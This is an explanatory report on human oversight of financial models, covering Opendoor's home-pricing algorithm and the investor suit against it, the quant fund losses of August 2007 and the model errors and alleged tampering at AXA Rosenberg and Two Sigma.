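The investors who sued Opendoor argued that people did the pricing because the algorithm couldn't. One former employee said pricing analysts produced about 90% of final offers. The same employee said managers kept telling analysts not to use the algorithm for those offers, because it was never accurate and would corrupt their own view of a house's value. Another former employee said about half of the properties went to human analysts for review at the initial stage. The investors compared the case to Zillow's.

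If these accounts are right, Opendoor was almost the reverse of Zillow, with analysts routinely overriding the model and managers actively discouraging deference to it. It still lost money in 2022, so deference to a model is a poor explanation for that loss. The analysts could correct errors about particular houses, but knowing that a kitchen is old would not help them predict mortgage rates six months ahead. In the example above, an inspector narrows the spread of the errors but would not remove a 3% error that applies to every house. It is unclear from the allegations who at Opendoor was responsible for forecasting the market, or how much the analysts' own prices depended on that forecast.

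Opendoor replied that it had never hidden its staff's role in pricing. It had told investors that its pricing team reviewed and finalised each offer, and that most, though not all, initial offers needed no human involvement. In February 2024 Judge Michael Liburdi agreed that it had disclosed enough about this role. He also rejected the comparison with Zillow, because Zillow had not told its investors about its overlays.

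The judge did find, however, that if the investors' allegations were true, six of Opendoor's statements would have misled people into thinking that its algorithm was pricing homes accurately at the time. But he dismissed the case because the investors had not adequately alleged that anyone intended to deceive them, or that the truth coming out had caused their losses.

The investors asked the judge to reconsider part of the decision, and he revived the claims over the documents Opendoor had used to issue shares, according to their lawyers' account in Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Opendoor Technologies Inc. Securities Litigation*. Those claims do not require proof of intent. The surviving claims concerned one statement, that the algorithms could adjust dynamically to the market. No court decided how accurate the algorithm was. Opendoor agreed to pay $39 million without admitting wrongdoing,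 and the judge approved the settlement on 7 January 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor's $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026).

### From eleven people to one

By then Opendoor had new management. Meenan (2025) reported in *Opendoor Floats Plan to 'Rebuild' During Q3 Earnings Call* that the company had nearly lost its Nasdaq listing in 2025. Its chief executive, Carrie Wheeler, resigned, and Kaz Nejatian, formerly chief operating officer of the e-commerce company Shopify, took over in September. Sherwood News (2025) reported that two of the founders, Eric Wu and Keith Rabois, joined the board.

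"We believe machines are better at pricing assets than humans," Nejatian told investors in November 2025, according to The Motley Fool's *Opendoor (OPEN) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Until mid-October, he said, up to 11 employees had worked on each purchase from an owner who came to the website. In many cases there was now only one, who audited the machine's work. He said AI was deciding what repairs a house needed, and assessments that used to take almost a day took about ten minutes. Opendoor was doing nearly 750 of them a week.

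Nejatian blamed Opendoor's earlier problems on a fear of risk so strong that the company barely bought homes. He said it had tried to protect itself with a wide spread between its buying and selling prices, which led to adverse selection because the only owners who accept a very low offer are "people who know things that you don't know". He planned to make stronger offers, buy more homes, and resell them quickly.

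The argument has some force. In the example, if the company doubles its discount to 10%, an owner accepts only if the model has overvalued the house by at least 7%. Only 8% of owners accept, and their houses are worth on average 9.3% less than the model's estimate. The company pays 99.3% of what the houses are worth instead of 100.3%, so another five points of discount improve its price by only one point. It also buys few houses, and those it buys have something wrong with them that the model missed. Such houses may also take longer to sell, which the example leaves out.

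Opendoor's inventory in September 2025 fits this description. It had bought only 1,169 homes that quarter, and 51% of its homes on the market had been listed for more than 120 days. The chief financial officer, Christy Schwartz, said the company had selected its older inventory under a strategy that put spread ahead of quality. Buying so few homes also raised the fixed cost per home. Opendoor reported fixed costs of $35 million for the second quarter of 2026, or $8,000 for each of the 4,378 homes it bought that quarter. Spread over 1,169 homes, the same costs would have been about $30,000 per home. So excessive caution probably contributed to Opendoor's losses, even if the company got slightly better value on each house.

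However, this argument is about how large a discount to ask for, which managers decide. A company can ask for a small or large discount whether people or machines estimate home values, so the failure of large discounts is not evidence that machines estimate those values better.

### What the staff were worth

Cutting staff saves Opendoor money on every purchase, but the company may also lose some of what the staff knew. Opendoor reported in its *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) that its operations expense per home bought had fallen from $8,400 to $3,000 in a year, a saving of $5,400. In the table, when the inspector reduces the standard deviation of the error from 5% to 3%, the average price falls from 0.3% above value to 1.2% below it, an improvement of 1.5 points. On a house worth $338,000, about the average in Opendoor's inventory at the time, that is roughly $5,200.

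If Opendoor had lost that much accuracy when it cut its staff, the mistakes would have used up nearly all of the saving, but it kept the money if the AI assessments were as accurate as the old ones. The comparison is rough because the table's error figures are made up and part of the saving comes from buying more homes. Still, it shows that a fairly small difference in accuracy could decide whether automation saves money.

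Nejatian's plan does try to collect private information. Owners record video and audio of the house in an app, AI turns this into a description of its condition, and a standardised inspection checks the description. A video won't record the smell of damp, and an owner can avoid filming a stained ceiling, so a lot depends on that inspection. The remaining employee's job is also difficult because, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts, someone whose findings matter only when the AI fails has less reason to look carefully.

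Opendoor has also expanded a programme called Cash Now, More Later, which pays the owner part of the money at once and the rest after the resale. The company promotes it mainly as a way to risk less of its own money. It should also reduce adverse selection, because an owner who hides a defect may get a smaller second payment.

### Results up to September 2026

For three quarters the new approach seemed to work. Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) reported that purchases had risen 46% in a quarter. Its *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026) said the homes it had bought for cash in late 2025 and in January were performing better than any in its history outside the pandemic years. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026) reported much worse figures for the most recent quarter.

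| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Gross margin | Listed homes on the market over 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 1,757 | 4,299 | 8.2% | 36% |
| July–September 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 7.2% | 51% |
| October–December 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 7.7% | 33% |
| January–March 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 10.0% | 10% |
| April–June 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 9.7% | 9% |
| July–September 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | 3.7% | 18% |

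The improvement up to June 2026 came partly from growth. A home that Opendoor bought in May can't have been on the market for 120 days by the end of June, so the more it buys, the smaller the share of old listings. Margins may also look too good at first, because the easiest houses to sell appear in the results first. In the second quarter of 2026, Opendoor bought almost twice as many homes as it sold, and the results for the unsold homes were not yet known.

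In August, Nejatian said that Opendoor could become profitable, on its own adjusted measure, at its current volume and costs, and that this did "not require an improved growth engine, margin expansion, or a housing-market recovery". Three months later, the company said it was behind on that goal because the housing market had slowed. Revenue for July to September rose 11.7% from a year earlier, but in August the company had forecast at least 20%. The August promise looks a lot like Opendoor's promise before 2022 that its margins would hold up in any market.

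The company lost $218 million in the quarter, but most of that loss does not reflect its pricing. For example, $96 million was share-based pay linked to market conditions. The $1.1 billion loss in the last quarter of 2025 reflects pricing even less, because $933 million of it came from retiring debt. The best sign of pricing trouble is a $53 million write-down of homes Opendoor still owned, more than double the write-downs of the previous two quarters combined. Opendoor had about 7,600 homes at the time, so the write-down averaged around $7,000 per home, or 2% of their value, compared with about $31,000 per home for Zillow in 2021.

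Some of the trouble came from outside Opendoor. McBride (2026) reported in *Part 1* of a housing-market overview that sales of existing homes in October were 8.8% lower than a year earlier and that the supply of homes, measured in months of sales, was the highest in over a decade. The median price was still up 0.4%, so Opendoor's homes had become harder to sell even though prices had not fallen generally. Its rival Offerpad also missed its revenue forecast, after mortgage rates rose quickly late in the quarter. Johansen (2026) reported in *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that Offerpad responded by buying fewer homes.

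Opendoor bought 11% more homes from July to September than in the previous quarter. It already had 2,310 homes under contract at the end of June, equal to nearly half of those purchases, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean its software missed the slowdown. But it had signed 6,908 purchase contracts between April and June. It last signed more than 6,000 in a quarter in the spring of 2022, just before its margin turned negative. Two occasions are limited evidence, and the new management had set out to grow, but a model that is slow to adjust to the market would also produce a surge in accepted offers just before a slowdown.

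The slow market and overly generous offers would both leave Opendoor with homes it can't sell, and nobody can tell from the published totals how much each contributed. It would help to compare sales of homes assessed by AI with sales of similar homes assessed by people in the same places and months. Even Opendoor can have only a partial answer until the homes it bought in the summer of 2026 have sold.

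## Quantitative funds in August 2007: whether to switch off a losing model

Managers of a fund that trades shares can see its profit or loss at any moment, whereas an iBuyer waits months to find out whether its model overpaid. But the fund's managers may still not know whether a loss comes from a bad model or a bad market. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the most consistently profitable computer-driven funds lost between 5% and 30% in the first part of that month, mostly in the week of 6 August. Their managers had a few days to decide whether to keep following models they had trusted for years.

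### Why borrowing forces a decision

A quantitative fund, or quant fund, uses a pricing model to sort hundreds or thousands of shares into cheap and expensive. In a market-neutral strategy, the fund buys the cheap shares and sells the expensive ones short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, ideally for less. Suppose it buys $100 million of cheap shares and shorts $100 million of expensive ones. If every share falls by 10%, the fund loses $10 million on the shares it owns and gains $10 million on its shorts. It makes money only if the cheap shares do better than the expensive ones.

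The difference is usually small, so funds multiply the gains with leverage, which means investing with borrowed money. If the two sides together earn $1 million in a day, a fund with $100 million of its own capital makes 1%, while a fund with $25 million makes 4% from the same positions. The second fund has $8 of positions, counting both sides, for every $1 of capital, so its leverage is 8:1.

If the second fund loses $5 million, it has $20 million left and its leverage rises to 10:1. If its lenders insist on 8:1, the fund must sell $20 million of the shares it owns and buy back $20 million of those it sold short, a fifth of its total positions. According to the model, these positions are now better bargains than before. But unlike a fund without debts, this one can wait to see if the model is right only as long as its lenders allow.

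In 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a private fund for wealthy and institutional investors), had borrowed heavily to bet that small price gaps between similar bonds would close. On 17 August Russia defaulted on its debt, investors rushed to the safest bonds, and the gaps widened. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone. In such a crisis, lenders demand more collateral through margin calls. Funds sell assets to meet these calls, which moves prices further and leads to more calls. In late September the Federal Reserve, fearing that a default would harm the financial system, prompted a group of banks to rescue the fund.

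### The week of 6 August

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The weight on each of the N shares is −(1/N)(R − M), where R is its return the previous day and M is the average return of all N shares that day. A share that lagged the average by 4% therefore gets twice the position of one that lagged by 2%. The strategy makes money if the previous day's moves partly reverse and loses money if they continue.

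Khandani and Lo applied the strategy to several thousand American shares and ignored trading costs, so no real fund could have earned the returns they calculated, but the trend is still informative. The average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into strategies of this kind. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund would have had to raise its leverage from 2:1 to nearly 8:1. Khandani and Lo think many funds did something like this because their investors had come to expect the old returns.

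| August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Monday to Friday, added up | −0.43% | −1.72% |

By Thursday evening the fund with 8:1 leverage had lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. It recovered most of the money on Friday, so its result for the week looked normal.

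The main share indexes barely moved on Tuesday and Wednesday, so the disruption was confined to the shares these funds traded. Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large market-neutral fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on American subprime mortgages. As it sold its cheap shares, their prices fell, and as it bought back the expensive shares it had sold short, their prices rose. Every fund with similar positions lost money, and many then cut those positions, which moved prices further in the same direction.

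They illustrate this with a deliberately silly strategy. Suppose several big funds buy shares with odd-numbered identification codes and sell short those with even-numbered ones. If one fund liquidates quickly, the others lose money, even though the codes have nothing to do with what the shares are worth. So a loss of this kind is hardly any evidence about whether a model prices shares well.

Friday's rebound is the best evidence for the theory, since prices would have had little reason to recover if the shares had been worth less. The losses were also worst among mid-sized companies, which suit such funds because their shares are easier to trade than those of the smallest companies and offered better returns than those of the largest. But Khandani and Lo called their conclusions tentative, and could not tell whether a lender forced the first seller to sell or the seller chose to as a precaution.

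Using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2011) concluded in a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, that funds had been reducing their positions throughout July. They found a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally buy when others need to sell temporarily withdrew, which would have made each further sale more damaging.

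Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, nobody should ever see even one. The funds' estimates of risk were therefore badly wrong, whether or not their estimates of value were right. The risk estimates came from years without such a sell-off and did not account for what would happen if many similar funds sold at once. Low measured risk had also made high leverage look safe. With leverage of 2:1, the simulated fund would have lost less than 7% by Thursday, so about three-quarters of the loss at 8:1 came from the extra borrowing. If managers deferred too much to a model before August 2007, it was probably the risk model.

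### The argument at Renaissance

Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, ran the Medallion fund almost entirely for its employees and a much larger fund, Renaissance Institutional Equities, for outside investors. The fullest account of the firm's week in August 2007 is an excerpt from the journalist Gregory Zuckerman's book on Simons, published as *Bitter Lawsuits. Epic Meltdowns. Vicious Arguments. Jim Simons’ Renaissance Made Him Billions* (Zuckerman, 2019).

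On Wednesday, Simons and about eight colleagues met in a room with wall charts showing how much more Medallion could lose before its banks demanded collateral. The fund had already had to find extra collateral for one group of shares. Peter Brown, who ran share trading with Robert Mercer, argued that the sell-off would be short and that the firm should stay with its system, or even buy more. Henry Laufer, Simons's longtime partner, said, "Trust the models — let them run." The system was already buying more on its own.

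Simons disagreed. "Our job is to survive," he said, and the firm could always buy again later. On Thursday Medallion started to sell, and prices fell further with each batch. By then it had lost more than $1 billion, or about 20%. Some of the scientists were angrier about the interference than about the losses, and one told Simons he was "dead wrong". On Friday prices didn't fall when Medallion sold more, so Simons stopped selling. By Monday both funds were making money again.

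Here a manager overrode both the model and the people who had built it. But Zuckerman also reports that Simons said he did believe in the system. Simons told outside investors much the same on Thursday, the day Medallion began selling. *RenTec's Quant Equity Fund down 8.7% for August* (Burton, 2007) quotes his note blaming "a large wave of de-leveraging" by similar funds, and *Hedge Funds Are Beginning to Disclose Recent Losses* quotes his assurance that "The culprit is not our Basic System".

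Simons was worried about the banks. If Medallion ran out of collateral, they would sell its shares, probably at a large loss to themselves, and nobody would lend to it again. Brown was arguing that the model still worked, and Simons that the fund might not last long enough to benefit, so both could have been right.

The usual suspicion about pay also doesn't apply very well here, because the people who wanted to trust the model had a lot of their own money in it. A Bloomberg article republished by Fin24 (2016) says that employees had to leave a quarter of their pay in Medallion for four years, and Simons was the firm's largest owner.

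The same article gives a different version of the week, in which the executives were "on the verge of capitulating" when the market recovered, and they learned not to "mess with the models". Zuckerman's version is more convincing because it describes the selling day by day and because staff later complained about the profits it had cost them. But both versions rely on what insiders chose to tell journalists. If Zuckerman is right, the lesson in the Bloomberg article comes from an account that omits the override.

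No one has published a figure for what the selling cost. A staff member told Simons, "We gave up a lot of extra profit." Medallion still ended the year up 85.9%, according to Fin24. The outside fund finished down 0.2%, and its investors withdrew $4 billion, according to Institutional Investor's *3 James Simons* (2008).

### Buying, and bringing in new money

AQR Capital Management, another large quant firm, had lost 13% by early August. On the Monday, its head of trading, Michael Mendelson, told its co-founder Clifford Asness that the losses had "the feel of a liquidation". On the Friday, AQR bet on its model and bought, and some traders credited its order with turning the market. The people who made that bet had spent the week telephoning others in the business to find out who was selling.

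Goldman Sachs had the money for a third option, which was to add capital to the losing fund. Its Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost $1.4 billion, or 28%, in two weeks, according to Business Standard's *Goldman Sachs pumps $3 bn into global equity fund*. On 13 August Goldman Sachs (2007) announced that it and several outside investors were adding $3 billion to the $3.6 billion that remained. It said market prices stood at a discount "not supported by the fundamentals", in effect saying that the model was right. It also said it had reduced the fund's risk and leverage.

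New capital reduces a fund's leverage without any selling. If capital rises from $3.6 billion to $6.6 billion and positions stay the same, leverage falls by 45%. InvestmentNews' *Troubled Goldman fund on upswing* (2007) reported that the fund gained 12% in the following week. By the end of Goldman's quarter it was up 16%, a profit of about $320 million on the $2 billion that Goldman itself had put in, according to Euromoney. Investors who had been in the fund all year were still down 20%.

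The rescue looked very clever at that point, but the fund lost another 10% in 2009. Goldman closed it less than three years after the rescue, when it had shrunk from a peak of $7 billion to around $200 million (Wood, in *Goldman takes GEO fund off life support*). Goldman seems to have been right that prices would recover in August 2007, but that didn't show the strategy was still worth running. The falling returns in Khandani and Lo's simulation suggest that strategies like it had been getting worse for years, and a model that declines gradually may never have a particular week in which it fails.

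### What each choice would have cost

The table uses simulated returns to show how much a fund could have gained or lost by switching off its model, because the real funds differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. The example fund begins Tuesday with $100 of capital and leverage of 8:1. The last column shows what its capital would have been if Friday had been as bad as Thursday. The table leaves out trading costs and the effect of the fund's own sales on prices.

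| What the fund does | Capital on Friday evening | Capital if Friday had repeated Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its positions the same size | $96 | $61 |
| Cuts back every night to stay at 8:1 | $93 | $66 |
| Halves its positions on Wednesday night | $90 | $73 |
| Closes everything on Wednesday night | $84 | $84 |
| Closes everything on Thursday night | $73 | $73 |

Holding on was the best choice only because prices recovered on Friday, and it was possible only if lenders allowed it. The fund that kept its positions had leverage of about 9.5:1 on Wednesday night and 11:1 on Thursday night. A lender with a limit of 10:1 would have made it sell on Thursday, a day before the rebound.

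Suppose those two Fridays were the only possibilities. A manager who cared only about the average result should have kept her positions on Wednesday night if she thought the rebound had at least a 65% chance. If another bad day would also have closed the fund, and she valued its future profits at $50, she would have needed to be 86% sure. Simons and Brown could therefore have agreed on the chance of a rebound and still disagreed about what to do.

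Hindsight is also misleading because the rebound depended on what the funds did. Prices could recover once the selling stopped or new buyers arrived. If a few more funds had sold on Friday, the recovery might have come later. Medallion's selling on Thursday must have added to other funds' losses. Khandani and Lo call the widespread risk-cutting "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", since it protected each fund that did it and hurt the rest.

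### Was the model broken?

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 2% chance that her model has stopped working. Then the fund has a terrible week. She estimates that a broken model would lose this much 1 time in 20, and a sound one 1 time in 10,000. Out of a million funds in her position, 20,000 would have a broken model, and 1,000 of those would lose this much. Of the 980,000 with a sound model, 98 would. So the chance that her model is broken is 1,000 out of 1,098, or 91%, and switching it off looks sensible.

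But the figure of 1 in 10,000 assumes that no other fund is selling the same shares. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that similar funds rush to sell, and that half the sound models would lose this much if they did. A fund with a sound model then has about a 1 in 100 chance of such a loss. Out of the million funds, 9,800 with sound models would have the terrible week, and the chance that her model is broken falls to 1,000 out of 10,800, or 9%.

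The manager can improve this estimate by finding out what other funds are doing. If there is a rush to sell, sound and broken models with similar holdings are about equally likely to lose this much, so her estimate goes back to roughly 2%. If nobody else is losing money, it goes back to 91%. A few phone calls could therefore reverse her conclusion without anyone examining the model or any company.

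An expert opinion about one stock would help much less. If a fund holds equal amounts of 400 stocks and an analyst corrects a 10% mistake about one of them, the fund gains 0.025% of the value of its holdings. The simulated strategy lost more than a hundred times as much on Thursday. An Opendoor inspector who smelled damp knew something about the one house the company was about to buy, whereas the useful private information at a quant fund was about who else held the same stocks and how much they had borrowed.

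Hardly anyone knew much about how far their positions overlapped with those of other funds. The firms thought of their strategies as their own, yet Renaissance found that rivals shared about a quarter of its positions. Peter Muller, who ran a quant group at Morgan Stanley, did get a warning. *How Market Turmoil Waylaid the 'Quants'* (Patterson and Raghavan, 2007) reports that after odd trading patterns began in late July, he heard rumours that unknown investors were buying and selling giant positions similar to his. His group lost $390 million in a single day in August, according to Bloomberg. But the rumours were weak evidence for dismantling a profitable portfolio, and the selling would itself have moved prices against him.

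The 1 in 20 may also be too high. A model that has stopped working picks shares roughly at random, and a random market-neutral portfolio would normally lose money slowly. When Asness explained how he knew that the cause was other funds' selling and not bad stock picking, he first mentioned "the very size of the moves", according to Time. If a broken model would lose this much only 1 time in 200, the chance that the model is broken falls to 1% in the crowded case, which is lower than before the loss.

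All these probabilities are guesses, and the 2% matters as much as the others. It would be far too low if somebody had found a fault in the model, as staff at the fund manager Two Sigma later did. The calculation also leaves out leverage. A manager who is 98% sure that her model is sound may still have to sell, because other funds rushing to sell could exhaust her collateral.

Goldman seems to have learned something like this. Global Alpha, another of its quant funds, lost 39.8% in 2007. Before the end of that year, the fund's managers added what they called a financial distress indicator to help it avoid a similar rapid sell-off.

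### Losses that last longer than a week

Every share that one fund buys is sold by somebody else, so it is not obvious what makes a trade crowded. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) looks at whether funds with the same strategy trade in the same direction at the same time, since each then pays for the effect of all the others' trades on prices. These losses can build up slowly. *Radical Complexity* (2021) estimates that if investors withdrew $250 billion over a year from strategies that buy cheap shares, a typical market-neutral fund of that type would lose about 20% from the selling alone.

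A slow loss is harder to interpret than the one in 2007, when a rebound within days largely settled whether the models were broken. Suppose prices recover within a month 80% of the time when the model is sound and other funds' selling caused the loss, but only 10% of the time when the model is broken. If the month passes with no recovery, the manager's estimate of the chance that her model is broken rises from 9% to 31%. That is high enough to worry her, but the model is still more likely sound than not. If investors are leaving gradually, as in the *Radical Complexity* estimate, even a sound model may go a year without a rebound.

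The pandemic produced a loss of this longer sort. Celarier (2020) reported in *Does Jim Simons Have the Zuckerman Curse?* that in October 2020 the outside fund that had lost 8.7% in early August 2007 was heading for its first losing year since the financial crisis. This time it was easy to see why a model built on past prices might fail, because nothing in those prices resembled a worldwide lockdown. A manager might reasonably have started from a 20% chance that her model no longer worked. With the other figures for the crowded case unchanged, a terrible week would then have raised that chance to 56%.

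Many funds also turned out to be less market-neutral than they seemed. *Quant Bust 2020* (2020) notes that holding equal amounts long and short does not protect a fund from a fall in the market. Suppose the shares it owns move by 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and those it has sold short move by 0.8%. If the market drops by 30%, the fund loses $36 on every $100 of shares it owns and gains only $24 on every $100 it has sold short. The paper argues that no machine-learning system, however elaborate, could have averted the losses of 2020. That is hard to prove, but a manager could have found an imbalance like this one beforehand without predicting a pandemic.

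In the autumn of 2026, losses again spread across many funds. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* attributed them to crowded positions in technology shares, along with geopolitical shocks and volatile credit markets. Funds that rely on human stock-pickers and funds that follow models both lost money. In the first week of November, funds that trade shares cut their risk faster than at any time in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. Hedge funds as a whole then lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November, their worst week since April 2025 (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*).

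These figures cover many kinds of hedge funds, so they can't show how much the quant funds lost or whether those that cut their positions did better than those that held on. They do show that many hedge funds lost money that month. A quant manager with losses therefore had some reason to think her model was still sound, but also a reason to expect more selling.

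## AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma: staff who knew the model was wrong

In June 2009, an employee of AXA Rosenberg, a Californian firm that managed money for institutions, found a serious error in the firm's model. The chairman told him and his colleagues to keep quiet about it. At Two Sigma, a large New York hedge fund firm, staff knew that too many people could change the models in use, but the firm took four years to do anything about it. Prosecutors say that during those years a researcher secretly altered models and raised his own pay. AXA Rosenberg's clients lost about $217 million and Two Sigma's about $165 million, and both firms repaid the money.

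### A mistake in the units

AXA Rosenberg's model picked shares "largely without human interaction", according to *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms. The model had three parts. The Alpha Model estimated whether companies' shares were good value. The Risk Model estimated how much the shares might move because of events at one company (specific risk) or something that affects many companies at once, such as trouble in an industry or a country (common factor risk). The Optimizer weighed value against risk and recommended a portfolio.

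In April 2007 the firm's research arm, the Barr Rosenberg Research Center, introduced a new Risk Model. Some of its components produced decimals and others produced percentages, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals before comparing them with the percentages. An error in the code that two programmers wrote to link the Risk Model to the Optimizer prevented this conversion, and common factor risk almost disappeared from the calculation.

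Suppose the Optimizer is comparing a portfolio of oil companies with one spread over many industries. Both have a specific risk of 5%, but the industry risk is 12% for the oil portfolio and 4% for the other. Unrelated risks combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the true total risks are 13% and 6.4%. If the industry risks are entered as 0.12 and 0.04 and the Optimizer treats them as percentages, both totals come to 5.0%. The Optimizer will then choose the oil portfolio if its expected return is even slightly higher.

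Clients had been complaining about a very similar problem, that their portfolios had too much money in certain industries, and they were unhappy with the returns. The research centre had tested the new Risk Model and run simulations before using it, but the simulations missed the error, and nobody independent had checked the two programmers' code.

### Who knew, and when

The employee who found the error was working on the next version of the Risk Model. Its results differed unexpectedly from the old version's, and he traced the difference to the missing conversion. He presented this to a small group that included Barr Rosenberg and argued for fixing it immediately.

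Rosenberg had co-founded the firm and written the original model. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) says he was also its chairman, owned or controlled 21% of it, and received large payments from client fees. He decided that the correction should wait for the new Risk Model and told the staff not to tell anyone. The employee asked whether the global chief investment officer should know, and Rosenberg said no.

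A team in London, which reported to the same chief investment officer, had been testing the model since at least the start of 2009 because clients had complained. It even discussed its findings with the employee who had discovered the error. By August, the team was getting close to finding the error too.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late June 2009 | Rosenberg, the research centre's director and a few staff learn of the error |
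| Early September | Research staff admit the error to the London team |
| 24 September | The investment committee approves a change that fixes the error in US portfolios, though some members don't know there is one |
| Early October | A director asks about poor performance, and Rosenberg tells the board he is "not aware of significant" mistakes |
| Late October to early November | The firm fixes the remaining portfolios |
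| Late November | An employee tells the global chief executive |
| 31 March 2010 | The firm tells the SEC, on the day its examiners arrive |
| 15 April 2010 | The firm tells its clients |

The firm had repaired the model everywhere before its chief executive learned that anything had been wrong with it. Meanwhile, in July 2009, the firm blamed market volatility for one client's poor returns, and in August it assured another that the Risk Model's common factor risks were working. Some of the staff who told clients this may have believed it, since those who knew about the problem hid it from colleagues as well as clients.

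Rosenberg's preference for waiting had some basis, because changing a live model can introduce new mistakes and a replacement was on the way. But judging whether to wait required an estimate of what the error was costing, and Rosenberg didn't ask for one. The research centre did only what the SEC called "rudimentary and limited analyses". The case for delaying the repair also doesn't explain why the chief investment officer couldn't know about the error.

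At least one other person, a senior executive, had argued for telling the chief executive, and he was later the first to offer to help the investigators (SEC, 2012). The SEC took no action against him.

### What the secrecy cost

AXA Rosenberg hired a consultancy, Cornerstone Research, to calculate the loss. For each account and each month, Cornerstone estimated how much extra common factor risk the error had added and how much the account had gained or lost from it. It assumed that the gain or loss stayed invested until the error ended. It found losses of $216.8 million in 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios, an average of about $357,000 each.

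This estimate is much cleaner than any for Zillow, because Cornerstone could compare the model with the same model without the error and didn't have to guess what sellers would have done.

Most of the loss probably came before anyone knew about the error. The fault was active for about 29 months in American portfolios and 30 in the others, and Rosenberg knew about it for the last three or four. If the loss had built up evenly, those months would account for 10% to 14% of it, or $22 million to $30 million. Losses in 2007–2009 can't have been that even, so this is only a rough guide. Still, an honest firm with the same untested code would have lost its clients a great deal of money.

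The two firms and their holding company settled with the SEC in February 2011 and paid a $25 million penalty on top of the repayment. Rosenberg settled in September, paid $2.5 million and agreed to be barred from the industry. None of them admitted or denied the findings. The SEC said these were its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

### Two Sigma's unlocked database

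A model's parameters set how strongly it responds to each piece of data, so changing them changes the model. Two Sigma kept the parameters of some of its models in a database, and staff warned that many employees had unrestricted access to it. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that, according to the SEC in January 2025, the firm had waited four years to address these warnings. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and had voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost money.

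When staff gave the warnings, they knew about a weakness but not about anyone exploiting it. The alleged exploitation began more than two years later, in November 2021.

Two Sigma combines forecasts from many models and wants each new model to add something the others lack. Jian Wu, a researcher there from 2018, built or helped build at least fourteen models that seemed to do this. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he then changed them so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. According to Stempel, the firm relied more on Wu's models because it believed they were distinct.

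A hidden copy of a forecast does harm even if the forecast is good. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among four unrelated forecasts, each with a volatility of 10% on its own. Together they have a volatility of 5%, and a fifth unrelated forecast would lower this to about 4.5%. But if the fifth is secretly a copy of one of the others, 40% of the money now follows that one forecast, and volatility rises to 5.3% while the fund's managers think they have made it safer.

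According to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025), the changes made some funds, including ones in which Two Sigma's own employees invest, $450 million that the firm had not intended, while other clients lost $170 million. The net gain was $280 million, so anyone watching only the firm's total profit would have had no reason to worry.

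### The case against Wu

Wu's pay rose from $2.8 million in 2021 to $23.5 million in 2022. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that he also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and that after the firm found him out, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. Two Sigma suspended him in August 2023 and fired him in 2024. It cancelled $8 million of performance grants but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses when he was charged.

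In a court filing in December 2023, Wu instead blamed any loss on "abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions" and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He also blamed a feud between the firm's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. The firm had told regulators in March 2023 that the feud was making it harder for employees to carry out important research and engineering work.

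Some of this fits what the SEC found. If many researchers were changing live models, the firm's controls were even worse than they would appear if only one dishonest employee had done so. But a habit of unapproved changes wouldn't explain misleading test data or an attempted cover-up, if those allegations are true.

In September 2025 prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Wu with securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC sued him the same day, seeking repayment, a penalty and a ban from advising investors. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive, and no arrest seems to have been publicly reported since. No court has ruled on the allegations, and he is presumed innocent of the criminal charges.

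Two Sigma has since done well. Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma executive to exit amid ongoing founders' dispute* put the firm's assets at $85 billion in October 2026 and reported that one of its main funds had gained 16% in the first nine months of the year. The founders, however, were still arguing over who should run the firm.

### Why a hidden fault can last

AXA Rosenberg's clients could see which shares they owned, and they correctly spotted that some industries were over-represented, but they couldn't see the code. An investor who thinks a human fund manager owns too many oil companies can ask him why and judge his answer. But these clients were asking about a decision nobody had consciously made, and they had to accept whatever explanation the firm gave.

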